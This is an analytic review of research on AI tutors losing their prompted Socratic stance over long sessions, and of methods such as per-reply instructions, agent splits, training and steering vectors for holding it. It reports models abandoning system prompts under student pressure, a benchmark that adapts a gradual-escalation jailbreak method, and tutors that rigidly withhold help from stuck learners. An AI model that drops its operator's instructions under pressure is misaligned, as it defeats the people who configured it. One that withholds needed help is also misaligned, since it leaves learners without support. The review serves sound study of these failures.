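When one violation spoils the rest of the session, as when a tutor gives away the answer, a natural measure is the number of turns before the first violation. But a longer session is more likely to contain a violation even without drift, when the risk is the same in every turn. If a tutor has a 10% chance of breaking a rule in each turn, independently of earlier turns, only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of 20-turn sessions will be free of violations.

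The *hazard* is a better measure of change. For each turn, it is the number of sessions that have their first violation in that turn, divided by the number that reached the turn without one. If the risk is a constant 10% per turn, the hazard stays at 10%. A session that ends without a violation counts in the denominator for every turn it lasted.

But the hazard can hide problems when students differ. Suppose half of the students never push for the answer and never get it, while the other half push constantly and get it in 20% of turns. The average violation rate stays at 10%, but the hazard falls from 10% in the first turn to 2% in the eleventh, because by then most of the students who push have already had their first violation and are no longer counted. The tutor seems to have improved, although it treats each student exactly as before. The hazard also excludes everything after the first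 violation, so a tutor that slips once can have the same hazard as one that gives up its stance for good.

### The same question at different points

The clearest evidence of drift is a worse reply to the same message later in the session. Repeating a question every few turns could hide drift, because the model would have its earlier answers in context and might copy them.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem. They let two chatbots talk for eight rounds, then went back to each round and replaced the user's message with a probe question. If the system prompt was to reply only in French, the probe might be an English question about what tourists do in London, and a program checked whether the answer was in French. The answers were never added to the conversation, so they couldn't influence later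 answers.

Not every probe has an answer that a program can check. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between AI characters, ask about a character's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the later one

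This measures how much a tutor's behavior changes, not how well it keeps its teaching stance. A tutor that gives away the answer throughout the session would score close to 0, while a good tutor that changes how it withholds the answer might score higher.

In *prefix testing*, researchers ask a model the same questions after conversations of different lengths. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) generate one long dialogue, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points, from no conversation to the full dialogue, and add the test questions after each resulting prefix. The questions are equally hard at every point, and the researchers need only one long dialogue to ask hundreds of them.

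The method would suit a Socratic tutor well. Researchers could record thirty sessions of twenty turns, cut each one after 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns, and continue each shortened session separately with each of the same ten student messages, such as "Can you just tell me the answer?" This would produce 1,500 replies to code. The added messages should be about a new problem, because the longer excerpts may already contain the answer to the original one.

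### What happens to languages, formats and characters

Li and colleagues demonstrated drift early on. They wrote 100 system prompts that set a language, an answer format, a character, facts to remember or a way of answering multiple-choice questions. In 200 conversations between randomly paired prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt. For instance, it could become more joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models are now old, so the result shows that drift can happen within eight rounds, but not how quickly it happens in current models.

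Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested newer models over much longer conversations. Seven models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In one kind of dialogue, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user made requests taken from real chats with AI models, such as a plan for four days in Lyon or a recipe for shortbread.

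An AI judge scored each reply on the character's knowledge, its style and whether the model stayed in character. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell faster when the user set tasks. The decline can't be due to the user becoming more demanding, because every model received the same messages regardless of its replies. The researchers also ran each dialogue with its messages in a different order. The prompt stayed in context throughout, since even the longest dialogues fit within the models' context windows.

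As the dialogue went on, the characters became more like the same model with no character assigned. On a personality test given after each piece of dialogue, their traits moved from the fictional character's towards the model's own. A program that looks for combinations of words typical of one group of texts found 41% fewer differences between the characters and the plain model at the end than at the start. Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost some.

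Some scores improved as the models drifted out of character. In the interview dialogues, for instance, answers to general questions gradually became as good as the plain model's. A tutor that slips into explaining could similarly score higher on general helpfulness while its adherence to the teaching stance falls.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues say these results are worrying because a Socratic tutor, for example, may start giving direct explanations, but they didn't test such a tutor.

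### Which conversations move a model

Models can also move away from their default behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then calculated the direction from the average role to the ordinary AI assistant. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

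Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI.

Only part of this movement is the kind of drift that matters for a tutor. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most on the user's latest message, rather than on its previous position. The conversations about therapy and AI may therefore have moved the model because the user's messages became more intense, and a question about code might have brought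 it most of the way back. The averages for late turns also include only conversations that lasted that long, the same problem as with the struggling students.

The results suggest that homework questions would keep a tutoring model near its default assistant character, because requests for specific tasks and technical explanations, which students send all the time, had that effect. Unfortunately, the default character also gives complete solutions. A distressed student might move the model away from its default, since emotional disclosures were among the messages that did so.

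The axis would be a poor measure of a teaching stance. In Llama, tutor and teacher were among the roles closest to the ordinary assistant, so a tutor that stopped asking questions and started giving answers might hardly move along the axis.

### When the prompt goes missing

An agent can also lose its character because the software stops sending the prompt. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic status checks, the agent answered its user as if Paul were somebody else.

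A software fault caused Paul's failure, which had looked like drift. The software sent the description of Paul only in the turn that started a session. When the session resumed, the model still received the conversation, but its system prompt no longer mentioned Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated checks had gradually weakened the character. But Paul never failed in 46 attempts to reproduce the problem with the character in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

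In the main experiment, the agent went through 1 to 15 status checks before a human wrote to it. It broke character in none of 20 sessions when every turn included its character description, and in 37 of 40 when only the first turn did. Without the repeated description, it broke character in all ten sessions with only one check, so the number of checks made no visible difference. Putting the description back restored the character in all ten sessions where this was tried.

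Conversation sometimes made up for the missing prompt. In 20 sessions without the description, the agent had just had an exchange with a human that was full of references to its character, and it kept its identity in all of them. In other sessions, 18 agents appeared to recover after the user corrected them, but only 1 of them answered as Paul when asked who it was. All 17 agents that had the description throughout answered as Paul.

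The study covers one model and one piece of software, and status checks are very unlike lessons, but it is still a good reason to check the logs before looking for deeper causes. If a student returns to a session the next day and the tutor has lost its prompt, adherence will suddenly collapse on the chart. The conversation might still look normal, since a model without a stance can be just as friendly and well informed. PharmaSim Switch avoids this fault by sending the pharmacist's prompt with every reply.

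### Spanish tutors that grow more alike

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tested an instruction closer to teaching. They told a Spanish tutor to limit its grammar and vocabulary to one of three levels of the Common European Framework of Reference: A1 (beginner), B1 (intermediate) or C1 (advanced). Four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters held 360 dialogues of nine turns each. In each dialogue, the same model played both tutor and student, with separate instructions and a separate copy of the conversation for each role.

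The prompts changed the tutors' language. On a Spanish readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, B1 tutors scored 4 to 9 points below A1 tutors on average, and C1 tutors 12 to 17 points below. But as the dialogues went on, the tutors' language generally became harder at all three levels, and the differences between the levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this *alignment drift*.

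The statistical tests don't directly support the claim about drift, because their equation didn't include the turn number. They compared the levels, allowing for differences between dialogues, and showed that the levels differ. The evidence that the levels converge comes from the plots. Testing for convergence would require a term for how the gap between levels changes from turn to turn.

Harder language moves an A1 tutor away from its prompt but probably moves a C1 tutor closer to it, because even the C1 tutors' average of around 70 corresponds to text for Spanish schoolchildren. The C1 prompt may have made these tutors' language distinct from that of tutors at other levels without ever bringing it to C1 level.

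The student is another possible cause. Its prompt said it was learning Spanish but didn't give its level. If it wrote like an intermediate learner, a beginner's tutor might have adapted to it. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge this possibility but don't expect human students to make much difference, since other researchers have found that models lose track of system prompts with real users too. But a real beginner can't suddenly write complex Spanish, so this effect should be weaker.

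The study also gave every tutor a level, so it can't show whether the tutors were returning to their default or moving toward the student's level. Scripted beginner's messages and a tutor with no assigned level would help to separate these explanations. The study provides reasonable evidence that small models gradually lost the differences their prompts had created, but not that the length of the conversation was the cause.

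### From 17.7% to 77.8%

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful tutoring in maths, physics and chemistry, compares 3,135 single student messages with 2,820 dialogues of five to eight turns. According to the abstract, "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in dialogues.

These figures cover only one of eleven categories of harm, the relationship between student and tutor. This category includes encouraging blind trust in the AI, taking decisions away from the student and fostering emotional attachment. Averaged over all categories, harm rose much less, by 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in maths.

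The dialogues were also designed to be harder. Hazra and colleagues adapted a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules, in which the user starts with innocent requests and gradually increases the pressure. In a dialogue about the price of socks, the student first asks for an explanation, then for a step-by-step solution, and in the fourth turn writes, "Just tell me the answer, please." A model that gives the answer at that point may have drifted, or it may give the answer whenever a student asks that directly. One could test this by sending the same message at the start of the dialogue.

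The scoring also makes drift hard to infer, because the AI judges marked a dialogue as harmful if harm occurred at any point. The tutor had five to eight chances to fail in a dialogue, compared with one in a single message. If each reply independently had a 17.7% chance of being harmful, between 62% and 79% of the dialogues would contain at least one harmful reply. The increase to 77.8% could therefore have occurred with little or no drift.

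But accumulation doesn't explain the other categories. In physics, 74% of single replies did cognitive harm, for example by doing the student's thinking. At that rate, more than 99% of dialogues should contain such a reply, but the judges found one in only 86%. False or misleading information appeared in 61% of single replies but only 12% of dialogues. The single messages and the dialogues must have differed in other ways, such as what the students asked and how the judges applied the definitions. Comparing the two sets therefore doesn't measure how a tutor changes during a session.

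Hazra and colleagues also don't report giving the models a prompt that told them how to teach, so their benchmark isn't evidence that a prompted stance wears off. It is still a useful warning that models often teach badly under pressure, and that testing single replies can miss this.

### Three explanations for drift

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why the stance changes over a long session: the prompt loses influence, recent turns pull the model away from the prompt, and the model returns to its default behaviour. All three can be true at once, but they predict different results in a prefix test.

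| Explanation | What a prefix test should show |
|---|---|
| The prompt loses influence | Adherence falls as the conversation gets longer, whatever it contains |
| Recent turns pull the model | Adherence falls after turns full of answers, but holds after equally long Socratic turns |
| The model returns to its default | Replies become more like those of the same model with no assigned stance |

Li and colleagues found some evidence that the prompt's influence fades by measuring attention, the weight a model gives each earlier part of the text when it produces the next word. In one part of the attention mechanism of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply between turns but stayed roughly constant within each reply. If added text were simply diluting the prompt's share, that share should also have fallen steadily within replies. Li and colleagues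 present attention decay as a hypothesis, because they showed only that it happens alongside drift.

Other studies also support the idea that recent turns influence a model's behavior. Li and colleagues' chatbot picked up its partner's instructions, and Lu and colleagues could largely predict a model's position from the latest message. In the experiment with fictional characters, models lost their characters faster during tasks than during interviews, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues allowed for differences in length. Recent turns can also help an agent stay in character, as when the exchange with a human kept Paul in character without the prompt. By the same logic, a tutor may find it easier to continue a session well after ten good Socratic turns, while a single leaked answer could lead to more.

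Some models influence their conversation partners more than others do. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into a style of its own. When two different models debated, they influenced each other, but Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly and changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A tutor's drift in a test may therefore depend on which model plays the student.

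Some drift may come from the test set-up. Luo and Laban reduced it by labelling the earlier messages from each agent's own point of view, so that the model could tell its own words from its partner's. After this change, their human reviewers found no cases of an agent starting to mirror its partner. A tutor that talks to a real student may be less prone to this confusion, so tests that pair two models could overstate drift.

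The return to default behaviour describes where a model ends up better than it explains why. The experiment with fictional characters documents this return well. Paul also reverted to Claude, but only after the prompt was gone. Models don't always move towards the default, since those in therapy-like conversations moved away from it. A model could return to its default because the prompt loses influence or because a series of ordinary tasks brings the default out, so this explanation depends on one of the other two.

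In a homework session, the growing length of the conversation, the student's requests for answers, and the model's default of giving them could all push the tutor toward giving answers. Watching such sessions can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to vary the length and content of the earlier turns separately and include a tutor with no stance. The best remedy depends on the result, because repeating the prompt should help most if the prompt's influence fades.

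### From vampires to tutors

Like fictional characters, prompted tutors probably lose their stance over a long session, though probably not to the same degree. Characters faded fastest in task-focused conversations, which tutoring resembles, and the model then returned to its default behavior, which in tutoring is to solve the student's problem.

There are also reasons to expect a teaching stance to last better. Every student question is an occasion to use the Socratic method, whereas a request for a shortbread recipe gives a model no particular reason to sound like a vampire. In that respect, a lesson is more like the interviews, in which characters faded more slowly. Most lessons are also much shorter than the dialogues with fictional characters, which were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT logs. The prefixes tested grew by about 11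 rounds at a time, so a twenty-turn session corresponds to the first three of the ten test points, and the losses at round 100 are weak evidence of how a session that short would go.

But nobody in those dialogues tried to talk the character out of its role, as students often do with tutors. Students also have a good reason to keep trying, so a study of fictional characters could underestimate how quickly a tutor gives in.

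Character and stance may also fade at different speeds. A teacher's personality is close to the ordinary assistant's, so a model should have little trouble sounding like a teacher for an hour. Withholding answers is much further from the model's default behavior. A judge that scores only the character would miss a tutor that stopped teaching Socratically at turn 12 but kept its name, warmth and patience to the end of the session.

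None of these studies tested how a Socratic tutor responds to the same request for the answer after conversations of different lengths. This experiment would be cheap and could use current models. Most of the models tested for drift date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models kept their fictional characters better than small ones.

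## Holding the stance by more than a prompt

A developer whose AI tutor gives in to a persistent student can write a more detailed prompt, which often helps. But a fixed prompt contains the same instructions whether the student is making a first attempt or asking for the answer for the sixth time. Some developers therefore renew the instructions before every reply, or split the tutor's job between several agents. Others change the model by training it further or by altering its activations while it writes.

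### New instructions for every reply

The pharmacist's state machine renewed the instructions by switching prompts when the apprentice had finished the checklist. In *PedRAG*, Nkambou, Nfor and Kengne (2026) built a tutor that gets new instructions after every student message. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to a model's prompt. The text usually contains facts about the subject, but PedRAG looks up teaching strategies.

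To prepare the system, GPT-4o processed about 85 pages on the Socratic method. From these it extracted 12 things to track about a student (such as the number of errors), 31 teaching actions, and 47 rules for when to use which action. Each student message then sets off the same steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the message and updates what the system knows about the student. Small programs calculate trends, such as whether the student is becoming more hesitant.
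2. The software finds the rules that fit the student's current state and picks one, with some randomness so that the tutor doesn't get stuck in a loop. If no rule fits, a fallback component chooses from all the strategies.
3. The software writes a new system prompt, which describes the Socratic method, the chosen action and the student's state. GPT-4o then writes the reply.
4. A monitor records whether the reply contained a hint, a question or an explanation. If the student makes no progress, gets frustrated or loses interest, the system intensifies its strategy, then tries another, and may finally switch to another teaching theory, such as direct instruction.

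Switching to direct instruction may be good teaching, but it violates a Socratic prompt unless the prompt allows it. Nkambou and colleagues wrote their switching rules by hand and present them only as a proof of concept.

They measure adherence by a violation rate, which they call the behavioral hallucination rate:

violation rate = (1/*N*) Σ *v*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tutor replies, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if reply *i* breaks one or more principles of the Socratic method and 0 otherwise.

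In the test, GPT-4o-mini played a struggling, a curious and an anxious student. The three tutors were a baseline, a tutor with only a Socratic prompt, and PedRAG. Each student studied four topics with every tutor, four times per topic. This produced 144 sessions with 903 tutor replies, which GPT-4o judged.

| | Baseline | Socratic prompt only | PedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 33.9% | 20.7% | 11.1% |
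| Minor violations | 11.3% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Major violations | 11.3% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Critical violations | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |

(The severities don't quite add up to the violation rates, probably because the rates are averages over sessions.)

PedRAG had about half as many violations as the prompt alone. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 16 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

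The prompted tutor had no critical violations, but it still gave away at least one answer. When a student asked for 7 times 8, the baseline tutor said 56, which counted as a critical violation. The prompted tutor also said 56 but offered to explore why, which counted as a major violation.

The judge also counted the reassurance "Yes, that's correct!" as a critical violation when an unsure student asked whether they were doing it right. SIT-Eval, by contrast, requires a tutor to accept a correct final answer without asking for the steps, so a tutor could do well on one test and badly on the other.

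Nkambou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o was both tutor and judge, but this matters less because it wrote the replies in all three conditions. A bigger problem is that the judge's rubric came from the same texts as PedRAG's rules, so PedRAG had more detailed guidance on what would score well than a tutor with an ordinary Socratic prompt. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed prompt containing all 47 rules, which would also show whether the benefit comes from the rules or from choosing a new one for each reply.

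PedRAG's most common remaining violation, about 40% of the total, was asking a frustrated student another Socratic question instead of offering direct support. In another 35%, mixed signals from the student led to the wrong action, and in the rest no rule fit the situation.

The violation rates are averages over whole sessions, so they don't show whether PedRAG prevents drift. Each session had only about six tutor replies, which left little time for drift to occur. Nkambou and colleagues tested only the Socratic method, so we don't know whether loading other texts is enough to give the tutor another stance.

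### Splitting the work

In *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, Puech, Macina and colleagues (2025) separate choosing a strategy from writing the reply. In their system, StratL, a language model first labels the student's latest message, for instance as a calculation mistake or a direct request for the solution. A fixed graph, designed with learning scientists, then selects the tutor's next aims based on these labels and the tutor's previous aims. Each aim adds a short instruction to GPT-4o's prompt, such as to give a hint but not the solution, and GPT-4o then writes the reply.

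The graph implements *productive failure*, a method in which students explore an open-ended problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. Like the pharmacist codebook, the graph draws on Reiser's theory of scaffolding. The tutor narrows the options when the student is stuck and raises difficulties to work through ("problematizes") when the student shows understanding.

Puech and colleagues first compared four tutors by having them work with simulated students on two problems. One was to invent a measure of how consistently footballers perform, and the other was to divide voting seats fairly between states. A tutor earned a point for each key step the student found without its help, up to four points. On the football problem, the researchers also counted how many different approaches the student tried.

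| Tutor | Approaches tried, football | Steps found, football | Steps found, seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratL | 2.34 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Basic tutoring prompt | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Always asks for the next step | 1.34 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Language model chooses the aims | 1.34 | 3.67 | 3.11 |

The tutor that always asked for the next step never gave one away, so it got full marks for withholding steps. But its students tried few approaches, and the point of productive failure is to have them try many. Ranking tutors only by how often they gave steps away would have put this one first. Each average comes from only three conversations, so small differences mean little.

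Puech and colleagues then randomly assigned 17 ninth-graders in Singapore to use StratL or the basic prompt for 15 minutes. On the football problem, students with StratL tried 2.6 approaches on average, whereas the basic prompt did not get students to try several. Only nine students worked on that problem, and the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05).

Those nine students also rated StratL as less helpful than the basic prompt (1.2 versus 2.0 out of 3). Puech and colleagues attribute this to productive failure, which leaves students stuck for longer. Misread messages may also have contributed, because GPT-4o can follow its instructions perfectly and still teach badly if a message is labelled wrongly. The labelling step, tested separately, scored 0.77 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect. One student complained that the tutor kept asking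 them to check an answer that was already correct.

Drawing such a graph takes expert work. Li, Zhu and colleagues avoid some of it with a system that generates a teaching plan from the steps of each problem's solution (*Planning-Guided Tutoring with Assessment-Driven Memory for Pedagogical LLM Tutors*).

Agents with different roles can also share the work. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which medical students interview an AI patient while an evaluator agent monitors the conversation. If the student is stuck, misses something important, settles on a diagnosis too soon or upsets the patient, the evaluator triggers a tutor agent. The tutor, which is instructed not to reveal the diagnosis, then gives a short Socratic prompt.

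This tutor had few chances to lose its stance because it sent only about one message per learning session (115 messages across 118 sessions in the published data). That may have been too few. Medical experts judged that 24.1% of the students' 2,350 messages, or about 566, warranted help. Some of these came from exam sessions, which had no tutor, but even if half did, the experts would have stepped in more than twice as often as the tutor.

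The experts also checked whether the patient stuck to its script and revealed information only when asked. They found clear problems in 0.68% of its replies. They didn't code whether the tutor's messages were Socratic, and the study didn't test one agent playing both roles. It therefore shows that an agent with a narrow role can keep to it, but not that splitting the roles helps a tutor keep its stance.

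A randomized trial tested the system with 100 medical students, 95 of whom finished. Students who trained with it scored 71.8% in a final interview with an AI patient, compared with 55.6% in the control group. The two groups' diagnoses were about equally accurate. But the control group had studied the same cases as text on a screen, without interviewing anyone, so practice with the AI patient could explain the difference even if the tutor contributed nothing.

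A separate model can also check each reply before the student sees it and have it revised if it gives away the answer, as in *FairTutor* (2026).

### Training a style, or training to follow instructions

Developers can train a model to teach in one particular style or to follow whichever style the prompt describes. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach, training a model for Socratic teaching on hospital ward rounds, where a doctor questions several trainees at once. AI agents played patients, students and a tutor, while two other agents checked the tutor's replies for medical accuracy and safety and sent faulty ones back for revision. The researchers trained the model on about 48,000 of these dialogues and then used reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge scored the model's replies against a rubric.

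Serious safety or formatting failures brought a large penalty, however good the rest of the reply was. These failures fell from 8–12% of early attempts to under 2%. The rubric also covers Socratic guidance, but failing that criterion doesn't trigger the penalty, so a reply that loses points for explaining too much can make up for them with good marks elsewhere.

Before each reply, the model writes a private analysis of the conversation so far, the teaching goal, each student and the group. It therefore reminds itself of its goal at every turn, much as PedRAG's software reminds GPT-4o.

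He and colleagues report that the model scored over 20% higher than its base model and got the highest average rating in a study with 200 medical students. These scores also cover medical safety and managing a group, so they don't measure the Socratic stance alone. The training dialogues had at most five turns, much shorter than many tutoring sessions. A hospital that wanted a structuring tutor instead would need new dialogues, a new rubric and another round of training.

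Google's LearnLM Team took the other approach in *LearnLM* (2024). The team had asked schools and education companies what they needed and concluded that no single definition of good teaching would suit them all. The schools and companies most wanted a tutor that followed their instructions, even when a student tried to get around them. The team therefore started each training conversation with a different system prompt describing the teaching in that conversation. Vague prompts did harm because the model learned to ignore them. Raters then judged how closely the model's replies followed the prompt, and reinforcement learning based on those judgements worked much better than training on examples alone.

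The model learned to teach only when prompted to, so Google could mix this material into Gemini's ordinary training without turning every chat into a lesson.

To test LearnLM, experts played students in conversations with it and with its base model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and other experts compared the conversations. These reviewers preferred LearnLM by an average of 13% on a scale of preference strength. Both models had the same system prompts, so LearnLM's extra training is the likely cause. But the experts who had played the students had no substantial preference. One complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when a student clearly needed them.

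Even a model trained to follow many styles may be much better at some than at others. In KMP-Bench, the later LearnLM 2.0 Flash did well at questioning but badly at demonstrating.

*Sherpa*, from October 2026, trains a tutor to adapt to the student instead. The tutor, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, earns a reward when a simulated student does better on a maths problem after the lesson. Each student has a hidden preference, such as comparing two methods or seeing one step demonstrated. If the tutor teaches in another way or reveals the final answer, the student learns nothing from the message and sends back a scripted complaint. The tutor has to infer the student's preference from these complaints.

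The students solved 36% of the problems alone, 48.6% after lessons from the untrained model and 69.0% after lessons from the trained one. Training raised the model's average score for teaching replies on MathTutorBench from 52.5% to 79.2%. The same base model scored 63.2% when trained with the earlier method in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), which also rewards the tutor for not giving away answers. In a separate comparison, high-school teachers preferred the trained Sherpa model's reply to the untrained model's in 79.6% of judgements, excluding ties.

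However, these gains don't show that the Sherpa tutor would keep an assigned stance. Its training taught it to demonstrate when the student wants a demonstration, which conflicts with a prompt that requires Socratic questions. It can also reveal every step except the final answer without losing its reward, which would count as leakage under the stricter rule in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Training also lowered the model's score for locating a student's mistake from 37.1% to 30.3%, and its score for Socratic questioning from 25.3% to 21.9%.

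### Steering the activations

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its replies in a particular direction without changing the prompt or the model's weights. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) learned such a vector from online maths lessons by 21 human tutors.

They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on all the lessons, so that it wrote like an average tutor. At each point in a lesson, they then paired the model's reply with what the real tutor had written, and searched for a vector that made the real reply more likely. The steering works as follows:

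new activations = activations + *α* × *δ*ᵢ × *v*

The vector *v* is the same for all tutors, *δ*ᵢ is the strength for tutor *i*, and *α* sets the overall strength. Tutors with a low *δ* tended to encourage students and guide them step by step, while those with a high *δ* were brief and focused on finishing the task.

An AI judge compared steered and unsteered replies with the real tutor's. In the middle of the lessons, where most of the teaching happens, it rated the steered reply closer in style 58.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. Stronger steering brought the style closer to the tutor's but reduced the overlap in wording.

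It isn't clear how much of this effect is individual style. The standard deviation of the *δ* values is only about a tenth of their average, so the adjustment is nearly the same for every tutor. Each training pair contrasted a human's reply with a model's, so the vector may partly make the model sound more human in general. Applying one tutor's *δ* to another tutor's lessons would help separate the two effects.

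A steered model can also get the content wrong. In one lesson, a student working out (1 + 3 × 4) / 2 forgot the 1 and suggested dividing 12 by 2, and the steered model replied "Yes" with a thumbs-up. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues note that they used a single dataset and did not include human evaluation or a comparison with prompting.

*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers finer control by using a separate vector for each of seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint, asking for a justification or stating the answer. During training, Qwen3.5-9B generates replies, an AI judge labels the moves in them, and the training adjusts each vector to make its move more likely. On three sets of tutoring dialogues, the steered model made the intended move in 81–89% of replies. Relevance and fluency stayed close to normal under moderate steering but dropped sharply when it was too strong.

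Thirty teachers then used sliders to adjust the tutor's moves in a conversation with a simulated student. Of the 30, 22 preferred the steered conversation, 3 preferred one without steering and 5 had no preference. But the teachers could adjust and regenerate the steered conversation until they liked it, which gave it an advantage. The unsteered tutor also had a neutral prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether steering works better than asking for the same moves in the prompt.

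The slider settings stay the same throughout the conversation unless the teacher changes them. This is awkward for a teaching stance, which usually requires different moves at different moments.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Evidence on the stance | Cost | Changing the stance | Risk of rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions for every reply | Half the violations of a plain Socratic prompt, with simulated students and an AI judge | Extra model calls for every reply | Load other texts (untested) | Keeps questioning frustrated students |
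| Planned teaching sequence | More approaches tried, in a very small field test | Expert design and an extra model call for every reply | Redraw the graph | Follows the plan after misreading the student |
| Separate agents | None on the tutor's stance | Several agents per session | Rewrite the tutor's prompt | Says nothing if the evaluator misses a problem |
| Training in one style | Higher teaching scores, which also cover other qualities | Thousands of dialogues and a training run | Train again | Uses the same style when another would work better |
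| Training to follow prompts | Expert preference over the base model | High for the company, low for the developer | Rewrite the prompt | Falls back on the styles it learned best |
| Steering vectors | The intended move in 81–89% of replies | About five hours on powerful hardware for PIVOT, plus access to the model's internals | Move a slider | Repeats a move that no longer fits |

For most developers, the most convenient method is to rely on the model's training to follow prompts, because the company that makes the model pays for that training. A developer can start with a recent model and a detailed prompt, then measure adherence turn by turn. PedRAG and StratL were both tested on GPT-4o, and newer OpenAI models comply with the company's Model Spec more often. A plain prompt may work better today than it did in those tests, which would leave less for the extra software in PedRAG and StratL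 to improve.

If adherence still falls during a session because the prompt is losing influence, new instructions before every reply should help. Steering should help too, because it acts on each new word however long the conversation gets. If one leaked answer makes the next more likely, it may be more useful to stop the first leak before it enters the conversation. These predictions are based on possible causes of drift. None of the studies above compared early and late turns to see whether its method prevented drift.

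A prefix test could compare a plain Socratic prompt, a fixed prompt with all 47 of PedRAG's rules, and PedRAG itself. If the long fixed prompt did as well as PedRAG after twenty turns, a developer could do without the extra software.

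## Whether keeping the stance helps students learn

A tutor that still asks guiding questions after twenty turns has kept its stance, but this does not show that the student needed questions or that the student learned anything.

A hypothetical beginner is writing a first Python program, which has to calculate bus fares with a discount for children and a surcharge at peak hours. The tutor is prompted to reply only with guiding questions and never to supply a step. It asks which adjustment the program should make first, and the student doesn't know. It asks what order the task specifies, but the task doesn't specify one. It asks how a child's peak fare would come out each way, and the student writes, "I can't work that out, that's why I'm asking you." The tutor asks five more questions, each reasonable on its own, and then the student closes the window. The tutor followed both rules in all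 eight turns, so its adherence is 100% and its leakage rate is zero. Most human teachers would have worked through a fare with the student by the fourth turn.

### Writing the exception into the stance

A defender of Socratic tutoring could reply that the prompt lacked an exception, such as direct help after the student has failed to answer three questions about the same decision. With that exception, the prompt also specifies when to help, and the same eight turns score 3 out of 8, or 38%, because every question after the third breaks the new rule.

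Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a tutor with a rule of this kind. When a learner is stuck on a decision, the tutor first points to where the answer can be found. If that doesn't help, it adds a specific hint, and then it works through a smaller problem with the same structure. It makes that one decision itself only if all three attempts fail. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind.

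In their experiment, 131 adults each did three Python tasks, one with this tutor, one with a tutor that only asked questions and one with an assistant that answered on request. All three systems ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tutor with the help rule frustrated learners less than the question-only tutor did. It also gave the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen compared with one in six. The question-only tutor was set to give the answer when learners said they were giving up or had been stuck for too long, and it couldn't offer smaller kinds of help before then. The study didn't measure learning, so it supports the rule only as a way to keep learners working.

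A written rule may still be a bad one. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, let their Socratic tutor send six replies before it stated the answer, while Hou and colleagues allowed three attempts per decision, and neither study tested other limits. The tutor also has to recognize when the rule applies. Learners often didn't answer the question Hou and colleagues' tutor asked, so the software had to infer from their messages whether the help had worked. A tutor can also break such a rule, as PedRAG did when it kept questioning frustrated students.

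### Whether the moment calls for help or challenge

No prompt can cover every situation, so some researchers ask teachers what a tutor should do at a particular moment. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, introduces TutorMoments, a benchmark based on transcripts of online maths lessons in which human tutors taught children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced maths teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or more demanding, and described what the tutor did instead or as well.

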